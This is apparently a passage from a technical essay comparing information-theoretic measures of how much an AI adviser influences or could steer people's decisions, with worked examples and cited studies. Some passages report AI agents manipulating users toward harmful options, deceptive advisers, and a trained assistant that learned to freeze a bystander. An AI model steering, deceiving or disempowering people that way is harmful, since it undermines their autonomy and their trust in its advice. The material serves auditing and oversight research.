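Mutual information stays low even if the AI occasionally varies its answer. If it says "A" once in a hundred times, the mutual information is 0.005 nats, while the average KL divergence from P0 is still 0.38. An AI that recommends one company's products, one political party or one treatment to everybody could therefore have enormous influence and a mutual information near zero. This seems to me the most serious objection to using mutual information alone, because consistent bias is one of people's main worries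 about a widely used adviser.

This measure instead rewards actions that carry information, as the agents trained by Jaques and colleagues illustrate. In one game, agents collect apples but can see only part of the map. An agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements signalled apples that another agent couldn't see. Constant movement would have earned no influence reward, because it would have carried no signal.

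Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages should benefit the listener, because the listener can ignore them and has learned to act only for its own reward. Their agents earned more collectively with the influence reward. But as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out, agents receive this reward for any effect they have on others, whether or not the others benefit. People are also less reliable than the trained listeners. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, many participants followed a manipulative agent to a harmful option.

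### An adviser that repeats what the person intended

Now suppose the person has already decided, and the decision is B 20% of the time. The AI works out the intention, perhaps from earlier messages, and recommends it. The person ignores the recommendation and does what they were going to do.

Answer and action always match, so their mutual information is the whole entropy of a 20/80 choice, 0.50 nats. This is more than three times that of the running example, although the AI changes nothing. Checking the identity doesn't reveal the mistake, because if one takes Pm to be whatever people do after hearing m, the average KL divergence from P0 is also 0.50 nats and the uniform push is zero.

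This is the agreement without influence described in the first section, and observed frequencies for Pm include it. Ay and Polani (2006) give a simple example in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, where two variables copy the same random bit and so share one bit of information, although neither affects the other. The problem doesn't arise in the running example because the AI picks its answers at random.

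### Holding the situation fixed

One fix is to calculate the mutual information separately within each situation and then average the results, which gives the conditional mutual information, I(m; a | s). The situation includes the person's intention. Once an observer knows that the person intends B, hearing the AI say "B" adds no information about the action, so the conditional mutual information is zero, as it should be.

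Cuff and Yu use the same device to restate differential privacy in terms of mutual information. Their version limits how much an output reveals about one person's record to someone who already knows all the other records. Without that condition, the limit would fail when records are correlated, as they often are in social networks. They also take the largest value over all possible distributions of the data. Ünsal and Önen (2022) observe in *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* that this resembles the formula for channel capacity.

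Conditioning can raise the mutual information as well as lower it. For the half-obedient, half-spiteful population from the first section, the mutual information is zero if the AI gives each answer half the time. Within the obedient group alone, or the spiteful group alone, it is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two equally likely answers.

The drawback of conditioning is that it brings back the problem of the constant adviser. An AI that always gives the same answer in the same situation has a conditional mutual information of zero, however people respond. Imagine an AI that tells everyone who intends A to choose B and everyone who intends B to choose A, and is always obeyed. It reverses every decision, but its conditional mutual information is zero because the intention already determines the answer. Janzing and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information never exceeds their own measure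 of causal strength, and warn that it can be far lower when the cause is nearly a copy of something else in the situation. This matters more when an AI tailors its answers closely to the user.

### Randomising the answers

The other repair is to break the link between intention and answer. An experimenter would choose the answers at random and check whether people's decisions reflect those choices. Ay and Polani compare this to tracing a river by adding a dye that isn't normally in the water and looking for it downstream. They caution that the analogy is imperfect because flows of information, unlike flows of water, are not additive, so adding a small amount of noise won't reveal how much information normally flows.

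Their measure, information flow, is the mutual information calculated from what people would do if somebody *set* each answer. Its simplest form keeps the frequency of each answer the same. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes it more generally as the mutual information when the cause is randomised. Information flow equals the ordinary mutual information, 0.148 nats, in the running example and is zero for a person who ignores the AI.

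Randomisation also reveals differences that observation cannot. Suppose the AI that repeats people's intentions has a user who would follow its answer half the time and their own intention the other half. Because the answer and the intention always agree, this user behaves exactly like the one who ignores the AI. If an experimenter shuffled the answers, the user would pick B with probability 0.60 after "B" and 0.10 after "A", as in the running example. With "B" given 20% of the time, the information flow is 0.11 nats.

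The figure of 0.11 is debatable because the AI hasn't changed any of this user's decisions and would do so only if it started giving different answers. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises the general objection that these measures depend on disturbing a system, so it is unclear how well they describe an undisturbed one. The figure is too high for an audit of what an AI has done so far, but it is useful as a warning about a user who would go along with worse advice.

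### What should a measure of causal strength satisfy?

Janzing and colleagues think information flow fails for a different reason. A version of an example in their paper uses the spiteful population again. Without the AI, each person would choose by tossing a coin. The AI now knows who is spiteful, so it says "B" to the people who follow it and "A" to those who do the opposite, and everybody chooses B. Every decision depends on the AI, but the mutual information is zero because the action never varies, and the conditional mutual information is zero because each type of person always hears the same answer. The information flow is also zero because half the population would choose B after either answer.

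*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies another causal version of mutual information, based on how much uncertainty about the effect falls when somebody sets the cause. This version does no better here, because setting the answers at random would turn a certain outcome into an even split, making the "gain" −0.69 nats.

The postulates of Janzing and colleagues are meant to rule out failures of this kind. They picture each causal link as a cable that one can cut, and require the following:

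- If a link has zero strength, a causal model without it must still be consistent with the data.
- If X affects Y and nothing else connects them, the strength is the mutual information between X and Y.
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed together.
- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information, given Y's other direct causes.
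- If a set of links has zero strength, so does every part of it.

Their own measure satisfies all five. It is the KL divergence between the usual distribution and the distribution after cutting a link and feeding its receiving end random values, drawn with the usual frequencies. In their example, older people request a vaccine more often, and it also fails more often in them. Cutting the link between vaccination and infection means giving the same number of doses to people at random. For an AI, it means shuffling the answers among users.

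Janzing and colleagues show that this causal strength splits into two parts, much as the average KL divergence from P0 does:

causal strength = I(m; a | s) + average KL(Pavg ‖ Pshuffled),

where both distributions in the last term are for a given situation, and Pshuffled is the decision distribution if the person received an answer meant for somebody chosen at random. The formula has the same form as the identity for P0, with shuffled advice in place of no advice.

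The measures give quite different results for the cases so far. All figures are in nats, and the last column compares each person's behavior with what it would have been in the same situation without advice.

| AI and user | Mutual information | Conditional mutual information | Information flow | Causal strength | Average KL from P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the intention; user ignores it | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
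| Repeats the intention; user would follow it half the time | 0.50 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Recommends the opposite; user always obeys | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | infinite |
| Always says "B" to the person in the running example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Gets spiteful and obedient users alike to choose B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Only the last column is zero exactly when the advice changes no decisions. Mutual information and conditional mutual information each have the same value across the first three rows, although the first two AIs change no decisions and the third reverses every decision.

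Causal strength gives sensible values in most of the cases, but it is still zero for the AI that always says "B", because shuffling identical answers has no effect. This follows from the postulate that the strength of an isolated link equals the mutual information. Janzing and colleagues chose to treat all values of the cause alike, and they contrast this with drug trials, where not taking the drug is a natural reference state and the question is what changes when a patient takes it. Advice resembles the drug trial because it has an obvious reference state, in which the AI gives no answer. This is a good reason not to adopt all of their postulates for an influence epsilon.

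*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) argues that neither information flow nor causal strength corresponds to a clear causal question. I think causal strength does correspond to one for advice, namely how much decisions would change if users received each other's answers. That is a reasonable way to measure the effect of personalisation. A comparison with silence would mix that effect with the effects of everything else the AI does.

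### Conversations

In a conversation, the person usually replies to the AI's answers and the AI adjusts, so each influences the other. The mutual information between all of the AI's answers and all of the person's actions combines the influence in both directions.

The mutual information between answers and actions can be a misleading measure of the AI's influence. *Finite State Channels with Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, by Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith, gives the example of a communication channel whose output is pure noise and whose sender repeats the last output as the next input. In terms of advice, a person decides each round by tossing a fair coin, and the AI's next answer is whatever the person chose last time. The AI has no effect on the choices, but after 100 rounds the mutual information between the two records is 99 bits, or 69 nats.

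Directed information separates the directions by respecting the order of events. For n rounds, in each of which the AI answers and the person then acts, it is

I(m₁…mₙ → a₁…aₙ) = the sum, over all rounds i, of I(m₁…mᵢ ; aᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the AI's answers so far help predict the person's next action, beyond what can be predicted from the person's past actions alone. In the coin-tossing example, every term is zero.

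Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko, who wanted a mathematical description of dialogue and tried it on a pair of monkeys. He distinguished a "dictator" pattern, in which one animal both acts less predictably and sends more information to the other, from a "hero" pattern, in which the two are about equally unpredictable but information still flows more strongly one way. James Massey later gave the measure its present form and proved a conservation law:

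mutual information = directed information from AI to person + directed information from person to AI,

where the second direction counts only the person's earlier actions. In the coin-tossing example, all 69 nats run from the person to the AI.

An auditor can also use the person-to-AI part to check how far predictions from transcripts differ from the results of an experiment. The information that flows from the person to the AI is exactly the average KL divergence between two predictions of what people do after a given series of answers, one made from transcripts and the other for the case where an experimenter sets the answers. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) explains that when this flow is small, one can identify causal effects reliably without running experiments.

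This works only if the transcript contains everything that affects both parties. An AI that guesses an unspoken intention can still get a misleading score. With a single round, directed information equals mutual information, so the echoing adviser again scores 0.50 nats. An AI that gives the same answer every round still scores zero.

Directed information can also miss influence when each party's record already contains the other's. Ay and Polani consider two systems that start in opposite states and copy each other at every step, so both alternate between 0 and 1. Two systems that never interact and reverse their own state at every step would produce identical records. Transfer entropy, a close relative of directed information, is zero in both cases, while information flow is one bit when the systems copy each other and zero when they don't. Janzing and colleagues note that directed information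 has the same weakness, since it too counts only what the person's own past couldn't have predicted. They add that slightly imperfect copying doesn't solve the problem, because transfer entropy remains close to zero. If a user and an AI have spent months repeating each other's opinions, directed information might show little influence in either direction.

### When mutual information is the right choice

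Mutual information is most useful when an AI is so widely used that nobody can observe unadvised behaviour. The identity holds with any distribution in place of P0, and a KL divergence is never negative. So if researchers randomise the answers within a situation, the mutual information is a lower bound on the average KL divergence from any baseline. In the running example, they could conclude that the AI's average influence is at least 0.148 nats without learning that the person would have picked B with probability 0.20 without advice. They could not put an upper limit on that influence, because the uniform push might be any size.

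Mutual information is also the natural measure if the concern is who controls the answers. Suppose a company can choose whether its assistant recommends its own product or a rival's. A regulator would care how much purchases depend on that choice, and may not need to know the effect of having an assistant at all. The same reasoning applies if an attacker can alter some of the answers.

Mutual information is a poor choice for rare disasters, even with perfect data. The AI from the previous section gives one dangerous answer in a thousand, and that answer raises the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to 1. Its mutual information is 0.008 nats, a small fraction of the figure for the running example. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the answers, so an AI that departs from its usual answer once in a thousand times can't score higher than this, whatever the departure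 leads people to do. If it gave the dangerous answer half the time, the figure would rise to 0.69 nats, although people would respond to each answer as they did before.

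## How much could the AI steer a person if it tried?

The AI that gives one dangerous answer in a thousand could start giving it more often tomorrow. Channel capacity measures what an adviser could do, by taking the highest mutual information that any mix of answers would produce:

C = the maximum, over all probabilities p(m) of giving each answer, of I(m; a).

The capacity of a noisy channel is the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably. Here the channel is the person, the input is the AI's answers, and the output is the person's actions. For the dangerous AI, the capacity is about 0.69 nats, no matter how rarely the AI misbehaves.

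### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. It is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to what its sensors later register. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, because it adds to the things they could do. If every action has a single certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. Randomness in the outcomes lowers it.

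When the agent is an AI adviser, its answers are the actions and the person's action is the outcome. Salge and colleagues define empowerment by what happens when somebody *sets* the agent's action, so an AI that repeats people's intentions to them has zero empowerment if they ignore it. They also stress that the agent might never use the mix of answers that achieves the capacity. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) therefore distinguishes potential empowerment (the capacity) from effective empowerment (the mutual information realised). If an AI always says "B" to the person in the running example but could say "A", its effective empowerment is zero and its potential empowerment is 0.149 nats.

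Empowerment also depends on how much the agent knows about its situation. In the half-obedient, half-spiteful population, an AI that can't tell the two groups apart has a capacity of zero, while one that can has a capacity of 0.69 nats with every user. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, average empowerment never falls when the agent can distinguish more situations. So an assistant that remembers its users has at least as much potential influence over their next decision as one that doesn't.

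In a conversation, the AI can also adapt each answer to what the person has just done. A calculation that fixes all the answers in advance misses this and can understate the capacity. The usual remedy is to maximise directed information instead of mutual information.

### Calculating the capacity

There is rarely a simple formula for the best mix of answers, but the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972, finds it by repeated adjustment:

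1. Start with a mix in which every answer has some probability, such as equal shares.
2. Calculate Pavg, the average of the decision distributions under that mix.
3. For each answer m, calculate its KL divergence from that average, KL(Pm ‖ Pavg).
4. Multiply each answer's probability by e raised to its divergence, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the mix barely changes.

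An answer whose effect stands out from the average becomes more frequent. This pulls the average towards it, so it stands out less in the next round. The starting mix has to include every answer because each round multiplies the probabilities, so one that starts at zero stays at zero.

In the running example, equal shares give divergences of 0.168 for "A" and 0.129 for "B", as in the previous section. Multiplying the shares by e^0.168 = 1.18 and e^0.129 = 1.14 respectively, then rescaling them to sum to 100%, lowers the share of "B" from 50% to 49.0%. It falls to 48.3% after the next round and 46.7% after ten, and settles at about 46.5%. The mutual information there is at its maximum, 0.149 nats (0.215 bits). The AI actually gives each answer half the time, which yields 0.148 nats, so its influence is already close to the maximum.

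### The smallest radius

At the best mix, both answers are the same distance from the average, 0.149 nats. This is no coincidence, because capacity has an equivalent definition:

C = the minimum, over all distributions Q, of the largest KL(Pm ‖ Q) for any answer m.

One can picture the decision distributions as points and Q as the centre of a circle around them. Capacity is the radius of the smallest circle that covers them all, although KL divergence is not a true distance. In the running example, the Q at the centre of that smallest circle gives B a probability of 0.333.

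No centre, including P0, gives a smaller radius, so capacity never exceeds the largest KL divergence from P0, which is 0.38 nats here. A programmer can use the same fact to decide when to stop the algorithm. In each round, the average divergence is a lower bound on the capacity and the largest divergence is an upper bound. These bounds are 0.148 and 0.168 at the start, and 0.1491 and 0.1497 after ten rounds.

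A small radius doesn't imply a small shift from P0. If "B" is the only answer an AI can give, the centre sits exactly on PB and the capacity is zero, although the person has moved 0.38 nats from the baseline. Zero capacity rules out influence only if silence counts as an answer, because the circle must then cover P0 too, and its radius can be zero only if every answer leaves the person at P0. An AI that can say "B" or stay silent has a capacity of 0.086 nats. In the running example, adding silence doesn't change the capacity, because P0 is 0.04 nats from the centre and already lies inside the circle.

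### How the privacy definitions rank

Cuff and Yu's mutual-information version of differential privacy is a limit on capacity. In terms of advice, it requires

I(m; a | s) ≤ ε, for every way in which answers and situations might occur together.

This amounts to a capacity of at most ε in every situation.

Cuff and Yu rank this definition among others. They call one limit stronger than another if a low enough value of the first can guarantee any desired value of the second. Silence counts as an answer in the limits below, which are listed from strongest to weakest.

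| What the limit applies to | Running example |
|---|---|
| Largest two-sided max-divergence between two answers | 1.79 nats |
| Largest KL divergence between two answers | 0.75 nats |
| Channel capacity | 0.149 nats |
| Largest total variation distance between two answers | 0.50 |

A limit on capacity is strictly weaker than a limit on KL divergence. For the patient who asks for an unfamiliar drug only after the AI mentions it, the KL divergence from silence is infinite, but the capacity is 0.004 nats when silence is the alternative answer.

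Capacity does limit total variation distance, which can't exceed √(2C). This bound is 0.55 in the running example, close to the true 0.50. If the number of answers or actions is finite, a limit on total variation distance also limits capacity, and Cuff and Yu treat the two as equivalent. But the limit on capacity loosens as the number of answers and actions grows. Suppose a person follows their usual routine 99% of the time whatever the AI says, and otherwise does whichever of N unusual things it names. The total variation distance between any two answers naming different things is 0.01, but the capacity is 0.01 × ln N. That is 0.007 nats for two options and 0.14 for a million, almost as much as in the running example. In open-ended work such as writing or programming, where the options are practically unlimited, even rare compliance can give an adviser considerable capacity.

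### Maximal leakage

Capacity describes what an observer could reliably read from people's actions over many repetitions, but an adviser with an agenda might be satisfied with improving its odds of getting the decision it wants. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) raises a similar objection in computer security. Its main example is an eavesdropper who uses the timing of a user's keystrokes on a remote connection to try to guess the password. A better chance of guessing correctly is enough for the eavesdropper, even if it can't reconstruct the password reliably.

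Their measure, maximal leakage, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an output can improve the chance of guessing any secret connected with the input. It has a remarkably simple formula, which for advice reads

L = ln( the sum, over all actions a, of the highest Pm(a) that any answer m can produce ).

In the running example, the highest probability of A is 0.90 and the highest probability of B is 0.60, so L = ln 1.5 = 0.41 nats.

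The formula can also be read as a measure of steering. Suppose a coin toss assigns the AI a target, A or B, and the AI gives whichever answer is more likely to lead the person to choose it. The AI succeeds with probability 0.90 when the target is A and 0.60 when it is B, or 0.75 on average. An AI that ignored its target would succeed half the time, whatever the person's habits, because the probabilities of A and B add up to one. Knowing the target therefore raises the AI's success rate by a factor of 1.5.

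With n possible actions, an AI that ignores its randomly assigned target succeeds with probability 1/n. An AI that pursues the target succeeds with probability 1/n times the sum in the formula. So pursuing the target always multiplies the probability of success by e^L. For the person who complies 1% of the time with any of a million unusual suggestions, e^L is about 10,000.

Maximal leakage depends on which answers the AI can give but not on how often it gives them. Like capacity, it is the radius of a smallest circle, but with max-divergence in place of KL divergence. P0 is one possible centre, so maximal leakage can't exceed the largest one-sided max-divergence from P0, which is 1.10 nats in the running example. The best centre in that example gives A probability 0.60 and B probability 0.40, and each answer multiplies the probability of the action it recommends by 1.5. Like capacity, maximal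 leakage has the flaw of being zero for an AI that can only say "B", unless silence counts as an answer.

Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is never less than mutual information or capacity, and that it can exceed them by any factor. The ratio is largest for small nudges. If people choose B 51% of the time when the AI says "B" and 49% of the time when it says "A", maximal leakage is 0.02 nats and capacity is 0.0002 nats. That difference of two percentage points would matter to a company trying to sway an election or a market.

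Maximal leakage does not help with rare disasters. Issa and colleagues assume that a system's designer can tolerate a serious leak if it is improbable enough. When the AI has only two possible answers, maximal leakage is exactly ln(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the person's decision under each answer. If the AI can either stay silent or raise the chance of a disastrous step from one in a million to one in a thousand, its maximal leakage is only about 0.001 nats.

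### One bit for any yes-or-no decision

Capacity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of available actions, so the maximum for a yes-or-no decision is one bit, or 0.69 nats. An AI that completely determines whether someone drinks tea or coffee reaches this maximum, as does one that completely determines whether a general launches a missile. An AI that can raise the chance of a disastrous step to one in a thousand has a capacity of 0.0004 nats, about 1,900 times less than the AI that controls the choice of drink.

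The number of possible answers also limits capacity, which is why some proposals restrict the length of answers.

A high capacity isn't evidence that an AI has done anything wrong, because capacity depends as much on how readily the person follows advice as on the adviser. It may still be the right quantity to watch if the worry is that a trusted adviser could change. Measuring it requires a way to search over answers the AI has never given.

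### Influence over things nobody cares about

A count of distinguishable outcomes also includes trivial ones. An assistant might choose freely among hundreds of synonyms in a letter without being able to change the letter's meaning. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object to empowerment on these grounds in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, arguing that it has no clear interpretation as the ability to attain goals.

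Their alternative, individual power, starts from a list of goals an agent might have. For each goal, one estimates the probability C that the agent would attain it if it tried, possibly discounted for delay. Individual power is then

ln( the sum, over all goals, of C^ζ ),

where ζ (zeta) sets how much reliable success counts for compared with a small chance of many things. With ζ = 1, an AI whose possible goals are the person's actions has an individual power equal to its maximal leakage, 0.41 nats in the running example. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ above 1 and suggest 2, which gives ln(0.81 + 0.36) = 0.16 nats.

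Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect this measure to capacity. Their link is goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal an agent pursues and what then happens. They prove a chain of inequalities:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ capacity.

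The lower bound comes from imagining an observer who sees which goal came about and guesses that the agent was pursuing it. If the agent usually succeeds, the observer is usually right, and Fano's inequality converts the observer's error rate into a minimum amount of information. The bound requires goals that are equally likely and mutually exclusive.

The paper is about humans who act in a world that an AI also affects, but for a single decision the same mathematics applies to an AI acting on a person. In the running example, with a randomly assigned target, the observer is right 75% of the time and the floor is 0.131 nats. Goal revelation and directed information are both 0.148 nats, and capacity is 0.149 nats.

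The chain means that a low capacity limits deliberate steering. With a capacity of 0.01 nats, no AI assigned one of two target actions at random could succeed more than about 57% of the time. But a high capacity guarantees nothing about goals, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with a pair of interfaces. In their example, a person has three moves and one of four possible goals.

- On the first interface, each move can flip one of seven switches or do nothing, and the switches have no bearing on any goal. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, so the capacity is 9 bits. Goal revelation is zero, and the person can attain nothing.
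- On the second interface, the switches are dead, but the person can always reach their goal. The only possible differences are which goal the person reaches and when, or that they reach none, which makes 13 histories and 3.70 bits. Goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals.

An assistant trained to maximise the person's capacity would choose the useless interface. The gap can grow without limit as one adds switches and moves.

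In another counterexample, a person uses an interface to pursue one of two goals. The interface delivers that goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about it, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody secretly swaps the controls, the interface delivers the other goal instead and the person never succeeds, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. This flaw in the measure matters less when the agent is an adviser steering a contrarian user, because an AI that noticed the user doing the opposite of what it advised could reverse its answers.

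Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments without such traps. Each environment had 50 states, and each state had eight possible actions leading to five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Capacity and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree 2% of the time, so the paper understates this agreement by likening it to a coin flip. But the environments contained no irrelevant outcomes and no swapped controls, so agreement would probably be lower in realistic ones.

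### The person's own power

We could instead ask how much control people have over their own lives with and without the AI. Human empowerment is the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states of the world. On its own, this capacity is nearly useless for judging advice, because advice doesn't remove any of the person's options, just as Oberman's driver could still take any road.

Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want to go to the hospital or the station, and two unmarked buses are waiting, one for each. Without advice, the traveller boards at random. They board the right bus 90% of the time with an accurate adviser and the wrong bus 90% of the time with a deceptive one.

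| | Right destination | Capacity | Goal revelation | Individual power (ζ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate adviser | 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Deceptive adviser | 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 | −1.61 |

Capacity is the same in all three cases because the traveller could always have boarded either bus. Goal revelation shows that advice matters but can't distinguish honest advice from deceptive advice. Only individual power can, because it uses a model of what people actually do when they want something. None of the divergences in the earlier sections could make this distinction. But to use individual power, somebody has to decide which goals to include and predict how people would pursue each one.

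Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a simpler statistic for monitoring a deployed system. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve a goal by chance, and the KL divergence between those two rates is a lower bound on goal revelation. Suppose there are ten possible goals and a typical interaction satisfies two of them. If users achieve their own goal 80% of the time, the rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and the bound is 0.83 nats. The bound is also positive when people achieve their goals less often than chance, so an auditor must check which rate is higher. The researchers advise against training an AI on this statistic because doing so would corrupt the measurement.

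Other researchers have trained assistants on approximations of human empowerment. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) taught language models to complete a programmer's code only up to the next real decision. The mutual information between what a programmer types next and the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about what they will type. Writing predictable code therefore gives the programmer little influence over the rest of the program, so the assistant can write it instead. During training, a language model estimated the likelihood of each stretch of existing code, and the assistant learned to supply the longest stretch whose likelihood stayed above a threshold.

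This training raised the success rate on competition problems by an average of 192% over conventional fine-tuning when another language model acted as the programmer. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 human programmers compared a trained assistant with an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
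| Suggestions per user | 208 | 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

In the human study, 78% of participants said they would prefer to use the trained assistant. They may have preferred it partly because its interruptions were shorter and rarer, since the study didn't include an equally terse untrained assistant. The simulations included one limited to 10 tokens, and it led to fewer correct programs. Neither experiment measured empowerment, and the training used only a rough upper bound on it. The results therefore show that leaving decisions to the programmer makes for a better coding assistant, but not how much control the programmer gained.

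Helping one person can also disempower someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The figures in each row below are the shares of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

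| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-directed assistant learned to freeze the bystander whenever they came near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. They also trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, using 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. The bystander gained in 52% of these layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

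These assistants moved objects and gave no advice, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an adviser would harm third parties. They also depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant left the box where it was, while a random one would sometimes have moved it. The bystander therefore counted as disempowered, even though it would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

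## What counts as "no advice"?

Every measure that uses the no-advice baseline, P0, depends on which comparison we choose, as the trapped bystander's result does. Nobody can observe what an advised person would have done without the answer, and "without the answer" might mean silence, a web search, a friend's opinion or a life without AI.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the unobserved alternative with potential outcomes. Each person has an action a(0) that they would take without the answer and an action a(m) that they would take after answer m. The answer changes the decision if these actions differ. But a person either sees the answer or doesn't, so researchers can observe only one of the two actions. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

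Experiments with many people solve part of the problem. If chance determines who sees the answer, the two groups are alike on average, and their choices reveal P0 and Pm. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) explains that they don't reveal how people's choices with the answer relate to the choices the same people would make without it, because nobody belongs to both groups. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) gives the example of a website test in which half the users shown the old version click, and so do half the users shown the new one. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have won over everyone who wouldn't have clicked before and put off everyone who would have.

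Suppose the probabilities in the running example are shares of a large group of people with settled views. After the AI answers "B", the share choosing B rises from 20% to 60%. The smallest and largest numbers of changed decisions that fit these figures are as follows.

| Choice without the answer → choice after "B" | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| A → A | 40% | 20% |
| A → B | 40% | 60% |
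| B → B | 20% | 0% |
| B → A | 0% | 20% |
| Decisions changed | 40% | 80% |

The minimum, 40%, is the total variation distance between P0 and PB. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) proves that, for any two distributions, the share of individual choices that differ is at least the total variation distance under every pairing, and that some pairing reaches this minimum. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes how to construct one. As many people as possible keep each action, so the share who keep it is the smaller of its two probabilities. Here 40% keep A, 20% keep B, and the remaining 40% switch.

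By the same reasoning, the AI changed between 10% and 30% of decisions after answering "A". It gives each answer half the time, so on average it changed between 25% and 55% of decisions. An analyst who doesn't know which answer each person received can use only the overall share choosing B, which rises from 20% to 35%. The lower bound then falls to 15%, while the upper bound stays at 55%.

In Oberman's model, people obey the advice half the time and otherwise ignore it. The advice changes a decision only if the person obeys and was inclined towards the other option, and nobody moves away from the advice, so the model gives the minimum share of changed decisions, 25%. If some people are contrarians, the true figure is higher.

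For rare actions, the bounds almost coincide. If an answer raises the share of people who take a disastrous step from one in a million to one in a thousand, it changed between 999 and 1,001 decisions per million. At least 99.9% of the people who took the step would not have done so without the answer. In general, if an answer makes an action r times as likely, at least 1 − 1/r of those who take the action do so because of the answer. For the answer "B", r is three and the minimum share is two-thirds. Since r can be as high as e raised to the one-sided max-divergence, this share gives the divergence a concrete meaning.

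Kallus is mainly interested in how many people a change harms. If B is the right choice, the answer "B" harms those who would have chosen B but pick A after hearing it, who could be 0% to 20% of the group. The answer "A" harms between 10% and 20%. So even an adviser that improves the average result may make 20% of its users worse off.

Knowing more about the people can narrow the range. In the half-obedient, half-spiteful population, where everyone would otherwise toss a coin, the overall share choosing B is 50% with or without advice, so the totals are compatible with anything from 0% to 100% of decisions changing. If researchers can tell the groups apart, they see the obedient half go from 50% to 100% B after the answer "B", and the spiteful half from 50% to 0%. Exactly half the decisions in each group must have changed. Kallus proves that the exact share of people harmed can be found only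 in cases like this, where everyone in a known group makes the same choice, either with the answer or without it. According to *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data*, observing the same people repeatedly also makes the bounds much tighter under plausible assumptions.

All this assumes there is a fact about what each person would otherwise have done. There may be no such fact for someone who is truly undecided. If a person picks B with probability 0.20 and chance decides afresh each time, two runs of the same unadvised moment would differ 32% of the time, and it would be odd to say that something had changed those decisions. Such a person still has a decision distribution, which is a reason to define epsilon by distributions and treat the count of changed decisions as a supplement.

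### Eight possible baselines

The table lists comparisons that researchers have used or could use. Each of them puts a different part of the AI's effect into "influence".

| Comparison | What counts as influence | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The facts, the wording and the reassurance of having an answer | Whatever the person reads into the silence |
| A refusal | The difference between advising and declining | Whatever the refusal signals |
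| A conversation on another subject | The advice itself | The effect of spending time with an AI |
| Static information | Dialogue, tailoring and any extra facts | The facts in the text |
| A search engine | What the AI adds to a search | Facts and biases that a search would also supply |
| A human adviser | The difference between the AI's advice and the human's | The influence that both have |
| Another model's answer | The difference between the two models | Any bias that they share |
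| The person's own earlier judgement | The revision after seeing the answer | Any effect on how the person first approached the question |

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of divergence. Suppose a web search would have raised the probability of picking B from 0.20 to 0.45. The answer "B" then has a log ratio of 1.10 nats relative to silence, but only 0.29 nats relative to the search.

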